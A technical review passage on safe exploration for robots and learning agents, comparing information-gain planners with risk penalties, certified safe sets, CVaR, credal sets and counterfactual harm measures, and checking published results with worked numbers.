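The first, the exposure, is a plain sum. The second, the failure probability, weights each cell's risk by the probability of surviving the earlier cells, as in the earlier sum over several hazards. For eight cells, each with a belief of 0.2 and a lethality of 0.7, the exposure is 1.12 and the failure probability is 0.70. The planner in the experiments uses the failure probability.

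Information gain is the amount by which the robot expects its uncertainty to shrink. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a cell with belief $q$ is

$$H(q) = -q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is in bits. A cell with a belief of 0.5 has the maximum entropy, 1 bit. At a belief of 0.1 the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 0 or 1 it is zero because the cell's state is considered certain.

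The simulated sensor detects 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cells. If the belief that a cell is hazardous is 0.5, one visit lowers the cell's entropy from 1 bit to 0.38 on average, a gain of 0.62 bits. At a belief of 0.1, the gain is only 0.27 bits. But with a lethality of 0.7, a visit has a 35% chance of destroying the robot at a belief of 0.5 and a 7% chance at 0.1. Dividing each gain by the chance of destruction gives 1.8 bits per unit of risk at 0.5 and 3.8 at 0.1, so the cell that offers less information per visit offers more for the risk taken.

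The gain for a whole path includes every observation the robot plans to make, even though the robot may be destroyed before it makes some of them. On the eight-cell path above, the robot reaches only five cells on average. Multiplying the gain from each observation by the probability that the robot survives to make it would correct this. The published score instead uses a separate penalty for risk.

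### The weight at which the robot changes its route

With a plain linear penalty, the score of a path is its information gain $I$ minus a weight $\eta$ times its failure probability $R$. Suppose path 1 is both more informative and riskier than path 2. The two scores are equal when

$$I_1-\eta R_1 = I_2-\eta R_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta^{*}=\frac{I_1-I_2}{R_1-R_2}$$

If path 1 yields 5 bits at a risk of 0.3 and path 2 yields 3 bits at a risk of 0.05, they tie when the weight on risk is 2/0.25, or 8 bits per unit of risk. The robot takes path 1 if the weight is lower and path 2 if it is higher.

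At a weight of 8, losing the robot for certain would cancel out 8 bits of information, so the weight is the damage measured in bits, and $\eta R$ is the expected harm. If a surviving robot would go on to collect another 20 bits that no other robot could collect, the weight should be at least 20, plus an amount for the price of the robot.

A planner that subtracts a weighted risk penalty from information can't select every sensible compromise. A third path, with 3.9 bits at a risk of 0.2, lies between the other two in both information and risk, but no weight gives it the highest score. At a weight of 8, it scores 2.3 and the others each score 2.6. A planner that instead maximised information with a risk limit of 0.2 would choose it.

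### Making rare hazards count for more or less

Srivastava and colleagues also test a nonlinear penalty. They replace $R$ with $w(R)$, using a formula that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 1998 to describe how people perceive probabilities:

$$w(p)=\exp\bigl[-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\bigr]$$

At $\alpha=1$ the formula returns $p$ unchanged. The table shows its effect for other values of $\alpha$, along with the weight at which the two example paths tie.

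| $\alpha$ | Risk of 1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 30% | Risk of 90% | Tie weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.177 | 0.334 | 0.723 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.00005 | 0.006 | 0.267 | 0.966 | 7.7 |

An $\alpha$ below 1 raises risks below about 37% and lowers larger ones, so the paper's description of such settings as conservative holds only for the smaller risks. Even when all the risks are below 37%, such a setting can favor the riskier path. At $\alpha=0.5$, the risky path stays ahead up to a weight of 12.8 instead of 8, because the formula raises the 5% risk far more than the 30% risk. The setting is more cautious mainly when the alternative is to stay at the base. At $\alpha=1$, the 3-bit path is worth taking at any weight up to 60, but at $\alpha=0.5$ only up to about 17.

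These numbers were calculated with the information gains held fixed. In the full method, the same formula also changes the probabilities inside the entropy, so the gains vary with $\alpha$. *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments* (2025) had already used that modified entropy for teams of robots. In both cases, the weighting affects only how the planner ranks paths. The robot still updates its beliefs by ordinary probability theory, and the weighting doesn't change how likely a hazard is to destroy it.

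### What the plain planner gained, and what it lost

The main experiment used grids of 15 by 15 cells, with hazards in 10% of cells and a lethality of 0.7. Each run consisted of 40 trips. A trip ended early if a hazard or a random breakdown stopped the robot, and the next trip started from the base. The table shows averages for four planners. Information is measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Predicted losses are the sum of the planner's own failure probabilities over the run.

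| Planner | Information gained | Predicted losses to hazards | Actual losses to hazards | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 41.7 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| Linear penalty, $\eta=2$ | 38.9 | 21.1 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| Nonlinear penalty, $\alpha=0.8$, $\eta=2$ | 18.5 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| Risk limit of 35% per path | 8.2 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 10.0 |

The planner that ignored risk collected the most information. Adding the linear penalty reduced that information by 7% and losses to hazards by 45%. Compared with the linear penalty, ignoring risk gained 2.8 nats but lost five more robots, or about 0.6 nats per additional robot lost. Moving from the nonlinear penalty to the linear one gained 20.4 nats and lost 4.4 more robots, or 4.6 nats per additional robot lost.

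The experiment favours the plain planner because losing a robot only cuts short the current trip. At 21 losses in 40 trips, a mission with a single robot would last about two trips. In one illustrated run, the plain planner's robot failed after one of its eight planned observations, while a robot on a safer path made all eight. Over 40 trips, with lost robots replaced without penalty, such early failures were not frequent enough to cancel the plain planner's lead.

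The planner's forecasts were also too pessimistic. They predicted 31 losses to hazards for the information-only planner, but fewer than 15 occurred. Breakdowns that ended trips early can explain less than half of the gap. Pessimistic forecasts matter most for the risk limit, which rejects any path whose forecast is too high. Srivastava and colleagues excluded settings with almost no exploration from their main comparison.

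At $\alpha=1$ the nonlinear score is identical to the linear one, so any difference between their results is due to chance. That difference was 0.1 losses per run here and 0.4 in a second experiment, much smaller than the gaps in the table. But the published averages include the linear penalty at only one weight, so they don't show whether a heavier linear penalty would do as well as the nonlinear one.

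The methods ranked in the same order in the second experiment, which covered four patterns of hazards, densities from 5% to 20% and lethalities from 0.5 to 0.9. The plain planner gained 44.2 nats of information and lost 19.9 robots, while the linear penalty gained 41.7 nats and lost 15.2 robots. Using $\alpha=0.5$ and a weight of 1 reduced the losses to 13.4 robots but also reduced the gain to 31.8 nats.

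Losing a robot can provide information about where hazards are. In *Bayesian Networks for Path-Based Sensors* (2026), robots explore without radio contact, and the base learns only whether each one survived its path. Suppose a path has two cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a hazard that always destroys the robot. If the robot returns, both cells are safe, but if it doesn't, the probability of a hazard in each cell rises to 56%, and the base can't tell which cell destroyed the robot. The paper also allows for robots that break down on safe ground and for robots that survive a hazard.

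### Hazards that a robot can see from a distance

The conflict is milder when the robot can inspect a hazard without touching it. In *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that searches an outdoor area for suspicious objects. It should get close enough to identify them but must not run into anything on the way.

SAFARI extends the Lambda-Field, the map of collision intensities, with a second layer for suspicious objects. The first layer records physical obstacles from a depth camera. In the second, each detection by an image-recognition network raises the cell's hit count $H$ in proportion to the network's confidence. A clear view of the cell without a detection raises the miss count $M$, but only if the robot was close enough to have seen an object of the expected size. With an expected radius of 0.2 metres, a miss has full weight up to 3.6 metres away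 and less beyond that.

An unseen cell starts with one hit and one miss ($H = M = 1$). To decide where another look would help, the software treats $H/(H+M)$ as an uncertain detection rate and calculates how much one more observation would reduce its variance. The reduction is 0.028 for an unseen cell and 0.0007 after eight full-weight misses, so the robot gives low priority to ground it has already checked.

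These values guide the robot at two levels. It first chooses a frontier, a point on the border between ground it has checked and ground it has not, by the score

$$(1-a)\,G - a\,D$$

where $G$ is the remaining need for observation near that point, $D$ is the distance to it, and $a$ is a setting between 0 and 1. It then plans the next few movements. Each candidate movement earns credit for new information and for progress towards the frontier, and loses credit for distance, turning and the risk of collision. The collision risk comes only from the first layer. A suspicious object that is flat, such as a chemical spill, would therefore attract the robot without adding to the penalty. The software can place a virtual obstacle around a confirmed object, which would fix this.

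The team ran 11 missions at a littered roadside, a row of storage tanks and a partly collapsed building. The robot covered 98.7% of the accessible ground on average and needed no operator 97.6% of the time. Operators sometimes intervened because it was walking straight towards an obstacle.

Coverage here means that the robot's calculated uncertainty was low. The robot could still miss objects, and over all missions it found 52 of the 70. On the roadside, raising the expected radius from 0.2 to 1.2 metres shortened the mission by 23% with almost the same coverage, but the robot found four of the eight objects instead of all eight. With the larger radius, the software counted a distant view without a detection as evidence that the ground was clear, although bottles and cans were too small to recognise at that distance.

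Preferring nearby frontiers had mixed effects. Changing $a$ from 0 to 1 cut the roadside mission from 744 to 471 seconds, but the robot found six objects instead of eight. At the tanks, the robot was also faster and found five objects instead of three. With one mission per setting, these differences could be due to chance. Kafkasyali and colleagues describe safety-aware planning as crucial, but every mission used the collision penalty, so the tests don't show how much it contributed. The objects were also harmless items such as bottles, number plates and backpacks.

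İşleyen, van de Molengraft and Arslan (2025), in *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping*, use two distances instead of probabilities. The cost of passing through a point $x$ is

$$\text{cost}(x)=\frac{\text{distance to unknown space}}{\text{distance to collision}}$$

with a cap on both distances. A point 3 metres from unknown space and 0.5 metres from a collision costs 6. A point with the same clearance only 1 metre from unknown space costs 2, but with a clearance of 0.1 metres it would cost 10. The robot thus stays near unexplored areas, where its sensor can pick up something new on the way, and keeps clear of walls. The distance to collision runs to the edge of the ground where the robot is known to fit, so unknown space counts as a possible collision as well.

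To choose a destination, the robot divides the size of each frontier by the total travel cost to a place where it can see that frontier. It drops a destination once there is nothing new to see from there. In simulated offices and a 6-by-6-metre laboratory, robots that ignored travel cost drove the farthest to complete their maps. Accurate travel costs mattered more than accurate estimates of information, because a robot mapping a whole building must eventually see every part of it. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a minefield, where some ground may never be worth visiting.

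The method assumes that ground mapped as free really is free, and like other distance measures it does not account for damage. İşleyen and colleagues did not test the ratio of distances against a simpler measure of clearance, so the ratio's effect on safety is unknown.

### Entering only ground already shown to be safe

Another family of methods does not let the robot take more risk to gain more information. The robot may enter a place only after its data show, with high probability, that the place is safe. It then considers information only when choosing which of the permitted places to visit next.

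*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents a method called CoLSAFE-MDP. Each cell of a map has an unknown safety value $g$, and the cell is safe if $g$ is at least a threshold $h$. On Mars, for instance, $g$ could measure how gentle the slope is. To start, the method needs a few cells known to be safe, exact knowledge of where each movement leads, noisy readings of $g$ with a known noise level, and a limit $L$ on how much $g$ can change per unit of distance.

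The limit $L$ lets the robot judge places it has never visited. If $l(s')$ is a lower bound on the safety of a known cell $s'$, then a cell $s$ qualifies when

$$l(s')-L\,\|s-s'\|\ge h$$

Suppose the lower bound is 0.3, the threshold is 0 and $L$ is 0.08 per cell. Cells up to three steps away qualify, since 0.3 − 0.24 is positive, but a cell four steps away does not. The robot must also be able to reach each new cell and return through safe ground. This rules out the flat floor of a pit that the robot could enter but not leave.

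The robot gets its bounds by averaging nearby readings. With the settings from the Mars test, ten readings near a cell estimate its safety value to within about 0.15, and a hundred to within about 0.10. More readings can't reduce this margin below 0.08, because neighbouring cells may differ by that much. The robot also keeps a second list of cells that might still turn out to be safe. It explores by driving to permitted cells that border those on the second list, choosing the one whose safety value is least certain.

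Murali and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, the robot never enters an unsafe cell during the entire run with probability at least $1-\delta$, where they set $\delta$ to 5%. They also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of steps and that the final policy is close to the best one confined to safe ground. This last guarantee is fairly loose, because with their discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the gap is at least 16, out of a maximum return of 100.

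In a test of CoLSAFE-MDP, a simulated rover explored terrain based on real elevation data from a Martian crater. Slopes above 29° counted as unsafe, which excluded a sixth of the map. The exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, with no safety violations. An older method took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe cell. The older method uses Gaussian processes, statistical models whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. CoLSAFE-MDP processes each new reading in the same short time, but it is more conservative and needs more readings.

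According to the paper, CoLSAFE-MDP also certified nearly three times as many safe cells as the older method, 1,979 against 674. But a 40-by-40 map has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of cells on that map. The older method also ran with a rule that stops exploration early, which would reduce its count.

The smoothness limit $L$ is the assumption most likely to fail. A floor next to an open stairwell is level right up to the edge, so readings from the floor would lead the method to classify the drop as safe. Murali and colleagues used the same $L$ for random grids and for a Martian crater, and they don't report checking whether the crater is that smooth.

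It is also a strong assumption that a rover on sand knows exactly where each movement leads. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes known probabilities for each possible result. It still assumes a safe starting area and a limit on how fast safety can change. The robot uses Gaussian processes to learn which states are safe. It accepts a state only if the state is safe, the robot can reach it without leaving the safe set despite random skids, and the robot has a guaranteed way back to the starting area.

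Skidding restricts which ground the robot may use. A level cell beside a cliff is acceptable if every movement is exact, but the robot can't stop there safely if its wheels sometimes slip sideways. Read literally, the conditions exclude even a very unlikely slip over the edge, while a penalty on risk would allow it if the information were valuable enough. The probabilities of slipping must also be known in advance, which is hard on a surface the robot has never driven on. Shinde and colleagues extend the approach to continuous movement and to a robot arm that has to push unknown objects without knocking them over.

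### Which missions suit a trade

Trading risk for information suits cheap, replaceable robots in places where only the robots can be harmed. It is also the only option described here for hazards that neighbouring ground gives no sign of, such as mines, if the robot's sensors can't detect them from a distance. A certified safe set would never grow past the first buried mine, because safe soil next to it is no evidence about the mine. A robot that accepts risk can also cross dangerous ground to a safe area on the far side, which a certified set can't reach.

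Certified sets are better for a single expensive rover, or wherever a mistake could injure someone. They require hazards that increase gradually and detectably, such as a steepening slope or rising radiation. Where a camera or laser scanner can recognise hazards from several metres away, methods like SAFARI and the distance ratio are enough for most exploration, and the remaining danger comes mainly from hazards the sensors miss.

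A mission can also rule out some risks and weigh others against the information they would yield. A rescue robot in a collapsed building could stay out of any area where its weight might bring rubble down on survivors until that area is certified safe. Elsewhere, it could accept a chance of losing itself if it expected to gain a set number of bits of information for that level of risk.

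## When does expected harm mislead?

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their estimated probabilities. A robot that accepts risk to itself in exchange for a set number of bits of information relies on both the average and the estimates, and either can mislead it. In some cases, damage is also the wrong thing to measure.

### A shortcut that pays on average

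In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) built a simulated driving task in which the route with the higher average score is also the dangerous one. A car must cross a 100-by-120-cell map. The direct route takes 91 steps and passes through a hazard belt twelve rows deep. Each cell in the belt carries a 1.2% chance of a crash, so crossing it carries a 13.5% chance ($1-0.988^{12}$). A safe detour takes 136 steps. Each step loses 1 point, arriving earns 300 points, and a crash loses 40 points and ends the drive.

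The detour always returns 164 points. The shortcut returns 209 points if the car gets through and about −85 if it crashes, for an average of 169.4. The shortcut's expected harm is about 40 points (a 0.135 chance of crashing × 294 points lost), while the detour takes 45 extra steps. An agent that chooses the route with the higher average takes the shortcut and crashes on about one drive in seven.

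One reply is that the damage figure is too low. If a crash did 80 points of damage instead of 40, the two routes would have the same average score, and with any more damage the detour would have the higher average. If 40 is correct, a company with a large fleet of cheap cars should take the shortcut, because it would earn about 5,400 points more over 1,000 drives. The average is a weaker guide for someone with one car who cannot make up for a crash on later drives.

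Conditional value at risk (CVaR) deals with tail risk by averaging only the worst outcomes. At a level of 10%, it is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. For a loss $L$ and a level $\tau$, the definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(L)=\min_{v}\left\{v+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,L-v)\big]\right\}$$

The minimum is at the $v$ that separates the worst share $\tau$ of losses from the rest. The other term then adds the average amount by which the losses in that share exceed $v$.

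The delivery robot described earlier falls into a stairwell on 15 of 1,000 trips and needs 200 hours of repair each time, so its average loss is 3 hours per trip. The worst 5% of trips are 50 trips, which include all 15 falls, so the CVaR at 5% is 3,000 hours divided by 50, or 60 hours. A route that caused 3 hours of wear on every trip would have the same average but a CVaR of 3 hours.

In the driving task, the worst 10% of shortcut drives all end in a crash, so an agent using CVaR at 10% compares a return of about −85 with one of 164. It takes the shortcut only if the chance of a crash is below about 1.5%, whereas the averaging agent accepts up to about 15%. For rare crashes, using CVaR has the same effect here as multiplying the damage by ten. Once the chance of a crash exceeds 10%, however, CVaR hardly changes. A route with a 90% chance of a crash would score about the same as the belt,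 so CVaR should only supplement the average.

### When there is little data behind the estimate

CVaR still depends on estimated probabilities. If the records contain no crash in a cell, the estimated crash probability there is 0, and the agent sees no bad outcomes to guard against. Löhr and colleagues therefore replace the single estimate with a credal set, which is a set of probabilities that are all plausible given the data. Theirs contains every crash probability that makes the recorded outcomes at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After $k$ observations without a crash, the highest probability in the set is

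$$\bar p = 1-0.15^{1/k}$$

This falls from 85% after one observation to 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The agent then picks the route with the best CVaR under the least favourable probabilities in the set.

The experiment compared three agents that planned from fixed records and could not collect more data. The number of observations per belt cell varied from 1 to 400.

| Observations per belt cell | Best average, single estimate | CVaR, single estimate | CVaR, credal set |
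|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 67 | Crosses | Crosses | Takes detour |
| 90 | Crosses | Crosses in 73% of runs | Takes detour |
| 167 to 400 | Crosses | Takes detour | Takes detour |

With 90 observations per cell, the records average about one crash per cell, but a third of the cells have none. The agent that uses single estimates can probably find a route through cells where cars avoided crashing by chance. Planning makes such errors worse because it favours routes whose risk the agent has underestimated.

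The averaging agent crosses at every sample size. The agent that combines CVaR with single estimates improves, but only after far more observations than an exploring agent could safely collect.

The credal agent never crashed, but this test could not show when it would be too cautious, since the belt really was dangerous. With these settings, it would need roughly 1,000 crash-free observations of each belt cell on its route before it used a safe belt. Its estimates also become more pessimistic on long routes, because it assumes that every cell is as dangerous as the data allow, which is unlikely to be true of all of them at once. Even with 10,000 crash-free observations of every ordinary cell, its upper limit on the chance of a crash along the detour was 2.5%. With 1,000 such observations per cell, the limit would be about 23%.

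Another of their tests, set in a simulated hospital, gives an idea of the downside of this caution. The program had to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, carried by far the largest loss, and the training data contained few patients from one unusual septic group. The credal method lowered the CVaR of the loss from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average loss from 1.63 to 1.97. The same rule with single estimates roughly tripled the average loss, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

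### Small risks over many episodes

A risk that looks negligible in one episode can become likely over a robot's working life. If the chance of a collision is 0.1% per episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 episodes is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

Expected harm is still valid here if the designer adds it up over the robot's whole working life. The mistake is to set a limit for one episode without considering how many episodes the robot will run. To keep the chance of any collision in 1,000 episodes at 5%, the chance per episode would have to stay at about 0.005%. Confirming such a low rate by counting would take about 60,000 collision-free episodes, sixty times as many as the robot will run.

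An agent that learns can do better, because its risk can fall over time. Suppose its risk of collision starts at 0.1% per episode and falls by 1% of its current value after each one. The expected number of collisions then never exceeds 0.1, however many episodes the agent runs, and the chance of any collision stays below 10%. But an agent that keeps taking new risks at a constant rate will almost certainly collide eventually.

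Correlation between episodes can lower the total chance of a collision. If one robot in 1,000 has a faulty sensor and crashes in its first episode, while the others never crash, a robot picked at random has a 0.1% chance of a collision over its working life, not the 63% calculated by assuming that episodes are independent.

### Equal totals, different patterns

Total cost can also hide how the costs were spread over time. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two paths that enter a forbidden zone, where each step has a cost of 1. The totals are similar, but one path stays in the zone for 8 steps in a row, while the other never stays for more than 3. Eckel et al. consider the long stay more harmful and less useful for learning, since the other path gives the agent more data about where the zone begins.

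Eckel and colleagues' measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. If both example episodes last 50 steps, their values are 0.16 and 0.06. The measure then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages these over training. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training, so that safe behaviour late in training doesn't mask unsafe behaviour at the start. They can also average only the highest values, as CVaR does.

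Circle2D is a small test in which the agent tries to get as near as possible to a point inside a forbidden circle. Cutouts in the circle's edge can lead it into dead ends. On the two hardest of the four levels, none of the five tested learning algorithms settled safely on the best permitted route.

EMCC suits harm that builds up over time, such as overheating or exposure to radiation. It does not suit a stairwell, where a single step inside wrecks the robot but gives a value of only 0.02 in a 50-step episode. Dividing by episode length also means that 3 unsafe steps in a 10-step episode score higher (0.3) than 8 in a row in a 50-step episode (0.16). The highest value in a batch also tends to rise with the number of episodes. Two of the tested algorithms collected at least ten episodes between updates, and the other three collected one. If each batch held the episodes between updates, the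 comparison put those two at a disadvantage.

Expected harm can differ between one long stay in a hazard and several short ones if damage depends on the length of each stay. Suppose the damage from a stay equals the square of the number of steps it lasts. Eight steps in a row then do 64 units of damage, while separate stays of 3, 3 and 2 steps do 22 in total. The agent would need to track how long it has been in the hazard, but the rest of the method could stay the same.

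### Losses that end all learning

A robot can recover from overheating, but it can learn nothing more once it is destroyed. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that asymptotic optimality, a common ideal of learning, leads to such losses in dangerous environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. A robot stuck at the bottom of a stairwell can meet this standard, because nothing else it could do would earn more expected reward.

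The proof uses the fact that the agent can never rule out a hidden reward. Suppose the agent has jumped into the stairwell twice, survived, and decided never to jump again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives the highest possible reward forever after a third jump. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment has to do well in that one too, so it must jump again. The same argument applies after any number of jumps. If each jump has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ jumps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

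Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a lot of freedom before it could no longer destroy itself. The word is too strong for some cases, and Cohen and colleagues themselves exempt chess programs. A railing that the robot can't climb would remove the opportunity to jump, but few people would call that robot incapacitated.

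The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. It also puts no limit on how long the agent might work before the fatal attempt, which could be centuries. A weaker version covers agents that approach the best reward only on average over time.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can avoid this outcome because it may stop exploring. In one of their examples, a safe button pays 0.5 at every step. Another button either never pays or starts paying 1 per step at some unknown step. At the start, trying the other button once and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.59 per step, against 0.5 for never trying it. If a try at step 100 pays nothing, the chance that the button will ever pay drops to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent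 stops trying the button, even though it may be missing a better reward.

An agent that weighs expected harm can give up in the same way if the damage of being destroyed includes everything it would otherwise have achieved. The theorem therefore counts against promising that an agent will eventually find the best policy, not against using expected harm.

Cohen and colleagues offer an agent called Mentee as a safer alternative. It never explores by itself, but sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions. At each step, the chance of deferring to the mentor is

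$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{0\le k<m}\frac{q_{m,k}}{m^2(m+1)},\qquad q_{m,k}=\min\left(1,\;\frac{\eta\,G_{m,k}}{m}\right)$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control, and $\eta$ is a setting. Near the start, the sum leaves out times before the first step. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee gives little weight to the distant future and that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities it considers.

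Mentee was tested on a simulated grid of 100 cells, where an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

The mentor in this test never made a fatal mistake, but most real teachers couldn't guarantee that. Cohen and colleagues also point out that Mentee is safe only in its exploration, and could still enter a deadly state when acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

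### Damage that would have happened anyway

Suppose a loose trolley is rolling towards a glass door and would do 10 hours of damage. A robot could push it into a wall instead, which would do 4 hours of damage. If expected harm includes only the robot's own collisions, pushing the trolley counts as 4 hours and standing by counts as zero, so the robot lets the door break. If expected harm includes all damage, the robot pushes the trolley, but the estimate doesn't show how much of the damage the robot caused.

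Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as doing nothing. If the agent takes action $a$ in context $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\int P(y^{*}\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^{*})-U(a,x,y)\}\,dy^{*}$$

where $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^{*}$ is an outcome it might have had, and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The harm is zero whenever the default would have turned out no better. In the trolley example, pushing therefore causes no harm and a benefit of 6 hours.

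Their medical example shows that this measure can distinguish actions with the same expected damage. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both drugs give a survival rate of 80%, so their expected damage is the same. The first drug kills no one, but the second kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm in this sense is 0.1.

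Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. This gain is 0.3 − 0 for the first drug and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting an extra harm penalty, $\lambda h$, from the utility, which favours the first drug for any positive $\lambda$.

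Measures of tail risk don't solve this problem, because they also ignore what causes a loss. In another example, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or it can cancel the investment and return $80. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade. CVaR at 10%, the average of the worst tenth of returns, would also favour cancelling, since it would be about −$65 with the trade. Yet the market would cause those losses, and the trade can only help Alice.

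Richens and colleagues prove that no scoring fix, such as penalising deaths from the second drug more heavily, works everywhere. Whatever score a designer gives to actions and outcomes, some change in the outcome probabilities will make the highest-scoring action more harmful than an alternative that is at least as good for the user. The proof assumes that the outcome matters to the user, and not just the choice of action. It doesn't establish how likely such a change is in practice.

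They also applied the measure to a model of how patients respond to an antipsychotic drug, with no drug as the default. A slightly lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

The distinction between damage and counterfactual harm hardly matters for a robot that explores alone among fixed hazards. If the robot would have been undamaged had it stayed at its base, all the damage it suffers counts as counterfactual harm. The two measures differ when people, vehicles or diseases can cause damage whatever the agent does.

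Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring the idea into learning over many steps. They subtract a penalty $\beta$ times the harm rate from each outcome, where the harm rate is the chance that the chosen action turns out worse than a reference action $a'$. If the outcomes follow normal distributions, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(a')-r(a)}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}$$

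Here $r$ is the average outcome of an action, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ are the standard deviations, $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of the two actions for the same person. The software then trains an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes.

$\rho$ can't be estimated from any amount of data, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person at the same moment. Suppose an action is better by 1 unit on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 24% if the outcomes are independent, 16% if $\rho$ is 0.5, and zero if $\rho$ is 1. Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of values for $\rho$.

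In their simulations, the method had the lowest average harm of the policies compared, and only a policy that ignored harm had better outcomes. They also used a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 months of records each. There, the policy that ignored harm had an outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. Depending on the penalty and $\rho$, the harm-aware policies had harm rates of 6.5% to 13%, a reduction of 51% to 76%, and their outcome scores were 6% to 19% lower.

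The policy that ignored harm has the same published harm rate for all three values of the correlation $\rho$, although the formula makes the rate depend on $\rho$. The evaluation may therefore have used a single correlation throughout, in which case it tests less than it appears to. The harm rate also compares only the immediate outcomes of each step. An agent speeding towards a stairwell would show no harm until the last step, so the method would need to compare outcomes over more steps to be useful for exploration.

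### An estimate is not a bound

An agent with several theories about its surroundings can average their predictions, but the average may be lower than the true chance of harm. If the theories seem equally credible and only a minority, including the correct one, predict harm, the agent can approve a harmful action. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but one badly mistaken theory could then block every action.

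In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give more weight to theories that fit the data. For a proposed action $x$ and data $D$, they choose the theory $\tau$ that maximises

$$P(\tau\mid D)\times P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

and use its probability of harm as the limit. The chosen theory is cautious, but it also has to be plausible. Suppose three theories predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 90%.

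| Plausibility of the three theories | Average prediction | Cautious limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 16% | 90% |
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.99, 0.009, 0.001 | 1% | 1% |

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations from the same source, the true probability of harm is no higher than this limit. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered and had some initial plausibility, and that the theories can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite.

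The theorem doesn't show how many observations are enough. If the theory that predicts 90% is correct but the data have been misleading, the plausibilities could match the second row of the table. The limit would then be 20%, far below the true risk. An exploring agent also breaks the assumption of independent observations, since its actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues derive other bounds for dependent data, but these hold only with a given probability, and raising that probability generally makes them looser.

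Several problems remain before a bound like this could guard a real agent. Someone has to specify what counts as harm and supply data about it. The proof assumes exact values for the plausibility of each theory, but software can only approximate them when there are many theories. An agent might also find unusual states in which harm occurs but is not recorded. A very loose bound would block safe actions, which could leave the agent too cautious to collect the data that would tighten the bound.

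### What better estimates would fix

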